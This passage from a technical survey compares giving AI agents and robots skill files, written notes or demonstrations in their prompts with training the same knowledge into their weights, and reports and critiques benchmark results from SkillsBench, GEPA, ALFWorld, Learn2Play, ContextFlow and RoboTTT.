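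The most comprehensive skills, which had the longest instructions, added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for those of standard length. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that any additional text would help. The small gain from the longest skills makes this unlikely, although those skills were used on different tasks from the shorter ones.

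Agents that wrote the skills themselves before starting a task did worse than agents with no skills. Their success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower in the three combinations tested. Some never opened the files they had written, some spent so much effort on writing that they had too little left for the task, and some followed their own confidently worded but wrong instructions. The next section covers agents that write notes after attempting a task instead.

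SkillsBench scores are hard to compare across papers. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the set of tasks has changed between versions, and that some of the tasks that remained got new instructions or skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence comes from agents that receive hand-picked skills and have no memory of earlier work. In practice, an agent has to choose from whatever skills are installed. The paper proposes a benchmark that tests agents under those conditions.

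### Skill files drawn from a document

Writing skills by hand takes a lot of work when every new manual needs its own. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models extract skills from the contexts in CL-bench. The original context stayed in the prompt, so the skills only restated information the model could already read.

The Ctx2Skill method uses several copies of a model whose weights stay fixed. One copy uses the document to write tasks and checks. A second attempts the tasks with the help of a skill file. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, regardless of which model wrote them. Other copies study the failures and revise both the skill file and the instructions of the copy that sets the tasks, so that its tasks keep exposing weaknesses. The process runs for five rounds of five tasks each.

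| Model | Context only | With skills from a single reading | With Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Skills from a single reading sometimes lowered scores. On rule systems, GPT-4.1's score fell from 14.8% to 12.3%. More rounds of revision did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with skills from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth, because the tasks had become extreme and the skills too specialised. Ctx2Skill therefore retests the skill files from all five rounds on a few of the easiest and hardest tasks, and keeps the one that does best on both.

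Skills transferred well from a stronger model to a weaker one, but less well in the other direction. Skills written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1 to 16.1%, almost as much as GPT-4.1's own skills did. Skills written by GPT-4.1 raised GPT-5.1 only to 23.1%.

These gains are consistent with the failure of self-written skills in SkillsBench, because the agents there had to write procedures largely from what their weights already contained. In CL-bench, the document contained the knowledge, and the models could test their drafts against it.

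### Against models trained on the same tools

*Confucius* (2023) trained a model to use tools in stages of increasing difficulty and compared it with other trained systems and with general models, including ChatGPT, that only read about the tools in their prompts. Its model did better both on the tools from its training and on new ones. It could not have memorised the manuals for the new tools, so at least part of its advantage came from a better general habit of using tools. However, the comparison is between different models, and ChatGPT in 2023 had far less training in tool use than current models.

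A fairer test would give one model the same tools, once as documentation in its prompt and once as training data. Houliston and colleagues came close to this for facts, since they used the same models to memorise them and to look them up. But they fine-tuned the models in both cases, and the tool was a simple database.

Training has a practical advantage when there are very many tools. At 100 tokens per description, documentation for 47,000 tools would take up 4.7 million tokens. The usual alternative to including it all is to retrieve a few descriptions for each request, which fails if the search misses the right tool. Fang et al. (2026), in *ToolWeaver*, instead gave each of nearly 47,000 tools a multi-part code and fine-tuned a model to produce the right one. They report significantly better results than earlier methods. *TInR* (2026) also trains knowledge of tools into the weights, and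 then trains the model to reason with it. It criticises earlier attempts for using small sets of tools and simple reasoning.

Tools also change after training. If a developer renames a parameter, someone can correct the description immediately, and every agent that reads it will get the new name. A model that learned the old name in training needs more fine-tuning, or a prompt that overrides what it memorised. The Kaitlyn and Kingston test by Bryan Chan and colleagues suggests that such a prompt will not always work.

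## Can an agent's own notes replace training on its experience?

An agent often has no manual, or has one that omits what it most needs. It can still learn by trying things and recording what happened. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote skill files before starting a task did worse than agents without skill files. An agent that writes notes after an attempt has more information, because it has seen the result.

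### From an attempt to a note

Suppose an agent is playing a text game in which it has to put a cooled apple on a table.

1. The agent carries the apple straight to the table.
2. The game ends and returns the outcome, a failure.
3. A language model, often the same one, reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson, such as "cool the item in the fridge before putting it down".
4. The harness stores the lesson and puts it in the context of the next attempt.

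*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early version of this loop, in which an agent reflects in words on one attempt and then tries again. *ExpeL* (Zhao et al., 2023) draws general insights from both successes and failures, and also retrieves records of earlier attempts.

Reinforcement learning starts with the same attempts and outcomes but uses them to change the weights. GRPO, the version described earlier, gives attempt $i$ in a group the value

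$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. If one of five attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The success gets a value of 2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, and everything in the failures less likely. These numbers don't identify the step that mattered, so it takes many attempts for the useful steps to stand out. A model that reads the record may notice immediately that the apple was still warm. It may also blame the wrong step, and then the next attempt starts with a false lesson in its context.

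### Rewriting the prompt or training the weights

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The GEPA program improves a prompt in rounds. In each round, it runs one prompt on three training tasks. A language model then reads the records of those runs, the scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

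GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation task, and picks the next one to rewrite from among them. The search tends to get stuck if it always rewrites the prompt with the highest average score. On four of the tasks, that simpler rule averaged 54.9, compared with 61.3 for GEPA.

The final prompts are long instructions full of lessons about the task. For example, one prompt for a system that searches twice before answering includes an instruction to use the second search for the wider region if the question is about that region but the first search found the population of a small parish.

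| Task | Before | After GRPO (24,000 attempts) | After GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: obeying rules about the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
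| LiveBench: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and used far fewer attempts on all six. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. IFBench is a weak example because GEPA gained less than two points there and GRPO ended up below its starting score.

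The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA received a list of the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO gained only one point there after 24,000 attempts, which suggests that the training run itself went poorly. Most of the GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, but when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a version of HoVer, the gap between GEPA and GRPO was similar.

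On AIME, however, training raised the score by 10.7 points and the prompt raised it by 4.7. The test has only 30 problems, which each system attempted five times, but the result is consistent with *WHALE*, where changes to the harness did little to improve performance in mathematics.

A practical advantage of the prompts is that they work with other models. The prompts written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts written specifically for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it to 65.2 and cost $86 to produce for all six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues do not give the cost of the GRPO runs.

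### Notes for a large model, training for a small one

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces its arithmetic with written lessons. The model tries each problem five times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model summarises them, writes down why the successful ones worked, and edits a running list of lessons. It went through 100 mathematics problems three times, for a total of 1,500 attempts.

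With this list in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large model that could also run code, went from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. Learning the list cost about $18. The paper compares this with ReTool, a model of 32 billion weights that cost about $10,000 to train and scored 67.0% on the 2024 problems and 49.3% on the 2025 problems.

However, DeepSeek's model was already well ahead of ReTool before it had any notes. The gains from similar starting points are more informative:

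| Model with 32 billion weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained as ReTool | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% | about $10,000 |
| Qwen3-32B, with notes | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% | about $4 |

At this size, training added 37 and 26 points, while notes added 4 and 6. The result therefore supports using a stronger model with notes, if one is available, over training a weaker one. It does not show that notes can do what training did for the weaker model.

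Using notes costs less upfront than training a model, but more per problem. Cai and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's model with notes costs about 2 cents per problem, compared with half a cent for the trained model ReTool on fully used hardware. At those prices, the extra running cost would cancel the saving on training after about 665,000 problems, which few specialised services would reach.

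As a side effect, training also lowered the score on a web-search test, from 31.9% for the original model to 18.3% for ReTool. Notes about mathematics can't cause such a drop, because the harness can leave them out during web searches.

DeepSeek's model had to attempt problems for its lessons to help. When it wrote the same number of lessons without trying any, it scored slightly lower than with no lessons at all. When it attempted problems but couldn't check its attempts against the correct answers, it gained only about one point on each test.

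### The same household games, three starting points

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, uses these games to compare notes with training. Qwen3-8B played 204 training games, and Zep's software turned the successful ones into 22 skill files. For each new game, the harness added the three best-matching files to the model's context.

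The trained system in the comparison, RSD, comes from *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It ran ten rounds of 200 games each on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. After each round, the model rescored its own actions using hindsight and notes from other games, and training adjusted the weights to favour those better-informed choices. The agent then played without the notes. A later section examines this approach.

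| Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep's skill files, weaker set-up | 42.8% | 75.4% | 32.6 |
| Zep's skill files, stronger set-up | 74.6% | 82.8% | 8.2 |
| RSD training | 62.9% | 76.6% | 13.7 |
| GRPO training, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 62.9% | 75.5% | 12.6 |
| RSD's notes in the context, without training | 62.9% | 65.4% | 2.5 |

Zep's weaker set-up gained the most. Its stronger set-up gained less than both kinds of training but reached the highest final score. These results are weak evidence of which method is better, because the systems had different starting scores.

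Zep's two set-ups differ only in the solved game included in every prompt. In the weaker set-up, it was always a game of putting an object in a place, so an agent that had to heat something had no example of heating. In the stronger set-up, the solved game matched the type of task. This change raised the score from 42.8% to 74.6%, almost exactly what the skill files achieved in the weaker set-up. Much of the skill files' 32.6-point gain therefore came from supplying procedures that a better prompt would have included. Success on heating games, for instance, rose from 4% to 65%.

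RSD's starting score of 62.9% lies between Zep's two starting scores. Zhou and colleagues did not publish their demonstration or their code, so Zep rebuilt the harness from the description in the paper. Nobody has tested RSD from either of Zep's starting points, or Zep's skill files from RSD's starting point.

Chalef and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing each gain by the initial failure rate. The weaker set-up removed 32.6 of 57.2 points of failure, or 57%. The stronger one removed 32%, and training with RSD removed 37%. Training still falls between the two set-ups, so the answer depends on which demonstration one considers normal.

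The tests also differ. Zep's table labels RSD's scores as results on games in unfamiliar rooms, but Zhou and colleagues averaged those games with games in familiar rooms. Zep's skill files helped less in familiar rooms, where they added 16.4 points in the weaker set-up and 1.7 in the stronger. Averaging Zep's gains the same way would give about 24.5 and 5 points.

The two papers also differ in who wrote the notes. In RSD, Qwen3-8B wrote its own lessons, whereas Zep's commercial compiler wrote the skill files. If the compiler runs on a stronger model, some of the improvement came from that model. This could help explain why notes added only 2.5 points in one paper and at least 8 in the other, although the notes also differed in form.

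Zhou and colleagues also tested Reflexion, which scored 66.1% with one attempt at each game, 76.0% with two and 80.7% with three. It therefore needed two attempts to match what RSD scored in one. A second attempt would probably help even without a written reflection, so not all of this improvement comes from learning.

From these numbers, I conclude only that a model with 8 billion weights can score in the same range using notes from about 200 games as it does after training on 2,000.

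### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model knows about fridges and microwaves before it plays ALFWorld. To test learning from experience alone, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games with invented or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. Agents play each game five times, or ten for hard games, and their weights never change. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three plays minus the average in the first two or three.

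| What the agent keeps between plays | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: learning gain | Claude Opus 5: average score | Claude Opus 5: learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier plays | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| A prompt and helper program, revised after each play (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
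| Procedures taken from successful plays only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Agents that kept nothing did not improve, so the gains in the other rows came from what the agents carried over. The paper emphasises that complete records can work better than summaries. They clearly did with Kimi K3, but with Claude Opus 5, Reflexion did just as well as complete records and EvoTest had a higher average.

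The harness mattered at least as much as the form of the notes. Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 with OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results or run a calculation, and 62.3 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Li and colleagues also report that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent, 84.3 compared with 81.8 for Claude Code. The comparison favours the humans because the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 players in each game after seeing the scores, while the agents' figures are averages over three runs. The same top players averaged only 53.5. A more useful difference is how they played after a bad game. The top three players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked.

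The benchmark didn't test any trained agents, so it can't show whether training would have done better. But a method like GRPO, which used thousands of attempts in the other studies, would have very little to learn from in five or ten plays. Notes are the more plausible option when experience is this scarce.

### How notes go wrong

If an agent's notes contain a false rule against trying something, the agent won't collect the evidence against that rule while it obeys it. In a Learn2Play game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and EvoTest added a rule to the prompt against trying many others, including one that would have worked. Complete records at least keep the original observation, so a later reader can see that the rule was based on a single failure.

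Repeated rewriting can also destroy good notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. A model rewrote all of the agent's notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

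Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by storing notes as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. After an attempt, a model draws lessons from it in one role and turns them into a few new or revised entries in another. Ordinary code then merges these into the list. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score by up to 17.1 points from a baseline of 42.4%, using only feedback from running the agent's code. It also took 86.9% less time to adapt than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with other ways of improving prompts and not with trained models, so the gain is evidence about how to keep notes but little evidence about whether notes can replace training. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its successor method needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE.

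Merging notes can also lose detail. Two versions of an AppWorld task had opposite rules, one about songs that were "liked and downloaded" and the other about songs "liked or downloaded". Zep's compiler kept one rule for both, and two of the agents then did worse with the skill file than without it.

Even an accurate note may not help with the task. In half of the Learn2Play games, the researchers could change the characters or layout between plays while keeping the rules. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per play when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5, which more often worked out why an action had succeeded, had a smaller drop in improvement, from 4.1 points per play to 3.5.

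Larger collections of notes make this harder because they contain more wrong notes to choose from. On a test of office tasks with 275 skill files, Zep's agents won between 73 and 94 tasks through the files and lost between 14 and 32, depending on the model and its settings. In a few of the lost tasks, the agent had read the right file. Irrelevant text can also do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for damaging prompts. They found that a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with an instruction about formatting, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. An ordinary stray note is unlikely to be that harmful.

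Finally, a model may be unable to follow good advice. In a Learn2Play game about an inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it then gave each guest the first safe room available and had none left for a later arrival. The agent learned from this failure and, in the next play, reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Smaller models don't always recover like this. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, Qwen3-8B scored 41% without skill files and 37% with them. Cai and colleagues report that notes lowered QwQ-32B's score on web searches from 27.5% to 25.5%, but that is a difference of one question out of 51, so it is safer to say that the notes did not help.

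Notes also depend on someone having succeeded at the task. Zep tested skill files from Claude Opus 5.5 on weaker models that handled requests from bank customers. The files added 17 points on tasks that Opus had solved in all four of its attempts, and 0.6 on tasks it had never solved. GRPO has a similar limit. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get a value of zero and the weights don't change. The two methods differ more when a model succeeds occasionally. Training can repeat the rare success until it becomes reliable, as ReTool's large gains in mathematics suggest, but a note can only describe the success, and the model still has to reproduce it.

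## How can a robot learn a task from a demonstration in its prompt?

Researchers often put a recording of a task in a robot's context, because written instructions leave out most of what the robot has to do. An agent in a text game can follow the note "cool the item in the fridge" by writing one command. A robot with the same note has to find the fridge, reach for the handle and pull hard enough to open the door, and its motors need new instructions many times a second.

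### What the recording contains

*ContextFlow* (Ding, Dai et al., 2026) represents a demonstration as an instruction in words together with sequences of camera images, joint and gripper positions, and actions. Given all of these, the robot model succeeded in 73.5% of simulated trials on four tasks it had not been trained on. Its success rate fell to 64.5% without the instruction, 45.0% without the images, and 29.0% without the positions and actions.

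Actions are harder for a model to handle than words. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, but a movement can have any length or angle, so rounding it to an entry in a list makes it less precise. Recordings are also long. One of a robot putting an egg in a box has about 800 time steps, each with images from several cameras. ContextFlow keeps 8 moments of video and 128 moments of positions and actions, then compresses them further.

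A recording can also include forces, which cameras often miss. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that a gripper's measured opening and contact force can show that it is holding something, whereas a command to close it does not. A grasp may last only a moment, and if software drops that moment when thinning out the recording, the rest can look like a different task. A video of a person contains no robot positions or commands, so the robot has to infer the movements from the images.

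### Matching the recording to the present scene

Suppose a person shows a robot how to pour from a jug into a cup, and the robot then has to pour from a bottle into a bowl. If it copied the recorded movements, it would probably spill the water. It has to work out that the bottle replaces the jug and the bowl replaces the cup, and then change its grip, tilt and pouring position. It also has to track which part of the recording it has reached, since it may move more slowly than the person did. Matching the demonstration to the new situation in these ways is the central difficulty, and every method in the survey needs a way to do it.

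The recording also does not show which of its features matter. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) propose in *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* that the robot should copy the kind of action, the choice of object, the order of the steps and the way of grasping. It should ignore the objects' exact positions, the demonstrator's speed and appearance, and the lighting and background. They acknowledge that some tasks need a different rule, such as matching the demonstrator's speed.

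Huang and colleagues sort the methods into four families according to what passes between the recording and the motors.

### Predicting the actions directly

In the largest family, which includes 123 of the 260 classified works, a network takes the demonstration as input and outputs actions. ICRT, the system in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024), does this much as GPT-3 continues a text.

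1. A person steers the robot arm through the new task by remote control, while software records the images, positions and actions.
2. The network turns each moment of the recording into two tokens, one for what the robot sensed and one for what it did.
3. A transformer receives these tokens, followed by tokens for the robot's current attempt so far.
4. The transformer predicts the next few actions. The robot carries them out, and the new images, positions and actions join the sequence.

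Attention lets each prediction draw mainly on the part of the recording that is relevant to the current moment.

RICL searches an archive for recordings that fit the robot's situation and gives them as examples to a pre-trained robot model, which generates the actions. The model can adapt an example to the scene, but this doesn't always work better than replaying the recorded actions. Replaying them worked better when REGENT, a similar system, was tested on simulated robot bodies it hadn't been trained on.

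### Moving a recorded motion to a new place

Geometric transfer, with 24 works, keeps the recorded motion and shifts it to fit the scene. In the simplest case,

$$T^{\text{new}}_{\text{gripper}} = T^{\text{new}}_{\text{object}} \left(T^{\text{demo}}_{\text{object}}\right)^{-1} T^{\text{demo}}_{\text{gripper}}$$

where each $T$ is a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. The last two factors give the gripper's pose relative to the object in the demonstration, and the first factor carries that relative pose over to the new scene. Suppose that, seen from above, the cup stood at (30, 20) in centimetres and the gripper closed at (30, 25). If the cup is now at (50, 10), the gripper should go to (50, 15). If the cup has also made a quarter turn anticlockwise, the offset turns with it, and the gripper should go to (45, 10).

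MT3 applies this idea to a library of demonstrations.

1. It uses the instruction to narrow the library down to suitable tasks.
2. Among these, it picks a demonstration whose object has a similar shape.
3. It estimates how the object's pose differs from the recording and moves the gripper to the matching starting pose.
4. It replays the recorded motion from there.

Adding a task requires only a new entry in the library, and less than 24 hours of demonstrations covered 1,000 tasks. Each of those tasks involved a single interaction, though, and longer tasks need a demonstration for every stage. The method also assumes that the same relative motion still works, but it may not if the new cup has a differently shaped handle or moves during the grasp.

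### Predicting the result first

In 22 of the works, a network predicts what should happen and then finds actions that would bring it about:

$$v^+ \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C_t, h_t), \qquad A_t \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid v^+, C_t, h_t)$$

Here $v^+$ is the predicted future, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the packing example.

Zero-WAM starts with a video of a person doing the task. From this and the robot's current view, one part of the network generates a video of the robot doing the task in its own surroundings. For the packing robot, that video would show the gripper reaching for the plates. A second part of the network works out the actions. In training, the second part received recordings of what happened next, but in use it must rely on the generated video. That video may show the right general approach but include a movement the arm cannot make, or leave out a necessary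 contact.

Li and colleagues also built their model on a video generator. The model succeeded in 66% of trials on seven new simulated tasks, compared with 26% without the demonstration video and 18% without future prediction.

### Choosing skills or writing a program

The other 91 works use existing skills or tools for the movements and use the context to choose which to call. Show-Harness does this in three steps.

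1. A model that reads both images and text looks at frames from a video and writes an outline of the procedure.
2. A planner reads the outline, looks at the scene and chooses the next motion command.
3. An interpreter built for that particular robot turns the command into movements.

The same outline can work on a different robot, but it contains only what the model wrote down. If the person in the video lifts each plate by its edge and the model writes only "pack the plates first", the robot learns when to pack the plates but not how to hold them.

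Other systems in this family write programs. In Code as Policies, a language model receives examples of commands paired with code, then writes code for a new command using the robot's existing functions for seeing and moving. GPT-Policy uses a general-purpose model to control such tools.

### Training a robot to consult the recording

A policy that receives a demonstration may still ignore it. If every training scene allows only one sensible task, the policy can learn to recognise the scene and act from its weights. Researchers therefore pair each demonstration $D$ with a different execution $\tau$ of the same task, and train the policy to predict the actions in $\tau$:

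$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(D,\tau)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_\theta(A_t;\, h_t, D)\right]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the error in predicting the actions $A_t$ from the history $h_t$ and the demonstration, averaged over the $T$ steps of the execution. ICRT and similar systems leave errors on the demonstration out of this average.

Suppose half the packing robot's training executions start with the plates and half with the bushings, all from identical empty trays. A policy that ignores the demonstration can do no better than assign each first move a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of one bit. A policy that uses the demonstration can bring this loss close to zero. But if every execution starts with the bushings, both policies can reach zero, so training doesn't favor the policy that uses the demonstration.

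The layout of objects in the training data must also differ between the video and the robot execution paired with it, or the policy can succeed by copying the recorded path. Li and colleagues paired videos of people with robot executions in which the objects had moved. When they tested the robot with the target object in a different place than in the video, it succeeded 79% of the time. A version trained on nearly identical layouts succeeded 51% of the time and tended to reach for the spot where the object had been in the video.

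The robot needed specific training examples to copy some features of a demonstration, but not others. It copied the order of steps about 95% of the time, whether or not training had included different orders in the same scene. It copied the grasp 82% of the time if training had included different grasps of the same object, and 49% of the time otherwise. Each test object could be grasped in two ways, so 49% is about what a robot would score if it always used the same grasp. Li and colleagues do not report the number of trials behind these rates.

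Training on a wide range of tasks also helps. Huang and colleagues describe a test of BPP, a system that learned to reproduce drawings from 10,000 demonstrations. Its average error was 9.5 pixels when the demonstrations covered 500 tasks, with 20 for each task, but fell to 5.1 pixels with 1,000 tasks and 3.4 with 2,000. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten characters, as networks trained on more characters relied more on the prompt. Explicit pairs may not be essential, since Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 learned from continuous recordings how to use demonstrations.

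### Against a policy fine-tuned on the same demonstration

ContextFlow is one of the few systems that researchers have compared with fine-tuning on the same demonstration. It uses a method called flow matching to turn a block of random numbers into a plan for the next movements in ten small steps. At each step, the network estimates the direction from the random number to the right movement. If the random number is 10 and the right movement is 2, the direction is −8, and ten steps of −0.8 each lead to 2. The network adjusts the whole block together, whereas in a model that predicts one movement after another, early mistakes can affect later predictions.

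Ding and colleagues compared ContextFlow with $\pi_0$, a pre-trained robot model that takes instructions in words. Many of ContextFlow's starting weights came from $\pi_0$. Both systems had trained on related tasks, and each then attempted four new tasks 50 times in simulation.

| System | What it received for each new task | Success in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | An instruction | 44.5% |
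| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | An instruction, and training on one demonstration | 72.5% |
| ICRT | One demonstration in the prompt | 38.5% |
| ContextFlow | An instruction and one demonstration in the prompt | 73.5% |

ContextFlow and the fine-tuned model differed by two trials out of 200, and each did better on two of the four tasks. So one demonstration helped about as much in the prompt as it did when used for fine-tuning. ICRT's much lower score shows that this result depends on the design of the prompted model.

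The new tasks were close to familiar ones, such as putting milk in a basket after training with other groceries. On two new tasks from a set with more varied goals, ContextFlow never succeeded at first. Ding and colleagues then added many more training tasks, which raised its success rate to 29%. On real robots, it succeeded in 25 of 60 trials across six new tasks, compared with 2 of 60 for ICRT. Ding and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model in those trials.

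### Finding the right few seconds

A whole recording contains many moments that are irrelevant to the robot's next movement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICI-VLA*, cut about 11,200 recordings into roughly 140,000 short examples, and their robot retrieves three that fit what it is doing. To train the search, they compared movements by dynamic time warping, which allows one movement to be slower than another:

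$$\text{DTW}(a, b) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \; \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} d(a_i, b_j)$$

Here $d(a_i, b_j)$ is the distance between point $i$ of one movement and point $j$ of the other. The minimum is over every way of pairing the points without changing their order. Suppose one gripper passes through positions 0, 0, 5, 10 and another through 0, 5, 10, 10. Their positions differ by 10 in total when compared moment by moment, but the difference is zero with warping, because the grippers make the same movement at different times. The robot's next movement is unknown when it searches, so the trained search uses only the instructions, images and positions.

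Yang and colleagues also hid some of the action numbers during training so that the model could not just continue a familiar sequence. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the full system succeeded in 60.4% of trials, compared with 31.4% without time warping and 10.7% when no numbers were hidden. The same type of model without any demonstrations scored 34.6%, though under a different test procedure. This suggests that demonstrations can lower a model's success rate if it uses them badly.

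On four kinds of physical task, with 250 trials each, ICI-VLA succeeded 83.2% of the time and $\pi_0$ 66.4%. The objects and layouts in the tests were new, but the archive already contained other examples of grasping, drawer handling and sorting. The result is therefore better evidence that demonstrations help a robot with familiar kinds of task than that it can learn a new kind of task from them. Yang and colleagues do not describe how they trained $\pi_0$ for these tasks, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole gap.

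A robot can also identify the demonstrated task correctly and still fail to carry it out. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, had their model draw the gripper's intended path on the camera image before predicting actions. Over twelve new tasks with ten trials each, it scored 71.7% on poking objects and 60.0% on moving them to a container, where a grasp alone earned half a point. ICRT scored 48.3% and 22.5%. The researchers examined 20 failures on each of two tasks and found that the path led to the wrong object or container in 40% of them on one task and 45% on the other. In the rest, the robot had identified the right task but missed the object, failed to grasp it or failed to place it.

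### Storing the recording in temporary weights

With attention, a robot has to look back over more and more data as its recording grows. RoboTTT instead stores the recording in fast weights, which, as the first section described, learn to predict the encoding $V_t$ from the encoding $K_t$. To read out what it needs, the policy gives the small network $f_W$ that holds these weights a third encoding, the query $Q_t$:

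$$O_t = f_{W_t}(Q_t)$$

This is closely related to attention. If $f_W$ is a single matrix that starts at zero, one gradient step on $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$ gives $W = 2\eta V K^T$, and the readout is

$$WQ = 2\eta\, V\,(K \cdot Q)$$

Apart from the constant, this is the linear attention of von Oswald and colleagues, although the match is not exact in practice because RoboTTT uses two-layer networks with learned starting values. The linear attention layer produced the result of a gradient step without changing any weights, whereas RoboTTT takes the step and keeps the new $W$ for the rest of the run. The time needed for each action therefore stays constant, even with a history of 8,000 time steps. But the networks have a fixed size, so they must compress the recording and may lose details.

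To teach RoboTTT to learn from videos, Jiang and colleagues paired each video of a person doing a task with an example of a robot doing the same task. The video changed only the fast weights. Training then used the error in the robot's actions to adjust the fast weights' starting values and the ordinary weights, including those that produce the three encodings. This slow training therefore determines what the fast weights record. For the circuit task, training covered 20 of the 80 arrangements, and the tests used the other 60.

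*Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts this with WAM-TTT, which also updates its memory from videos of people. The paper proposes using fast weights only for information that the robot cannot get from its current view or retrieved records. If an engineer saved the changed fast weights and loaded them for every later run instead of resetting them, the same gradient steps would produce lasting in-weights learning.

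RoboTTT can also learn from its own mistakes during a run. Jiang and colleagues had a person take over whenever the robot went wrong. The usual method trains a policy on the corrections and discards the mistakes. RoboTTT updated its fast weights on both but counted only the corrections in the loss, so it learned which correction follows which failure. With no person intervening, it then performed 36% better than the same model without this training. On the longest test, a five-minute assembly with ten stages, RoboTTT completed 2 of 10 runs, while the systems it was compared with completed none.

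## How many training demonstrations is one demonstration in the prompt worth?

In Ding and colleagues' simulated trials, one demonstration helped ContextFlow in its prompt about as much as it helped $\pi_0$ through fine-tuning, an exchange rate of roughly one to one. Two robotics companies published results in August 2026 that imply quite different rates. The exchange rate is the number of training demonstrations $N$ for which

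$$S_{\text{trained}}(N) = S_{\text{prompted}}(1)$$

The left side is the success rate of a policy after fine-tuning on $N$ demonstrations, and the right side is the success rate of a policy with one demonstration in its context. The answer depends as much on which policy we fine-tune, and how, as on which policy we prompt.

### Seconds in the prompt, minutes of training

GEN-1.5, Generalist AI's robot model, has a 30-second context window, which holds a recording of 3 to 12 seconds followed by the robot's current observations. With this prompt, Generalist AI measured an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets. Training the model for ten gradient steps on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, gave 83%.

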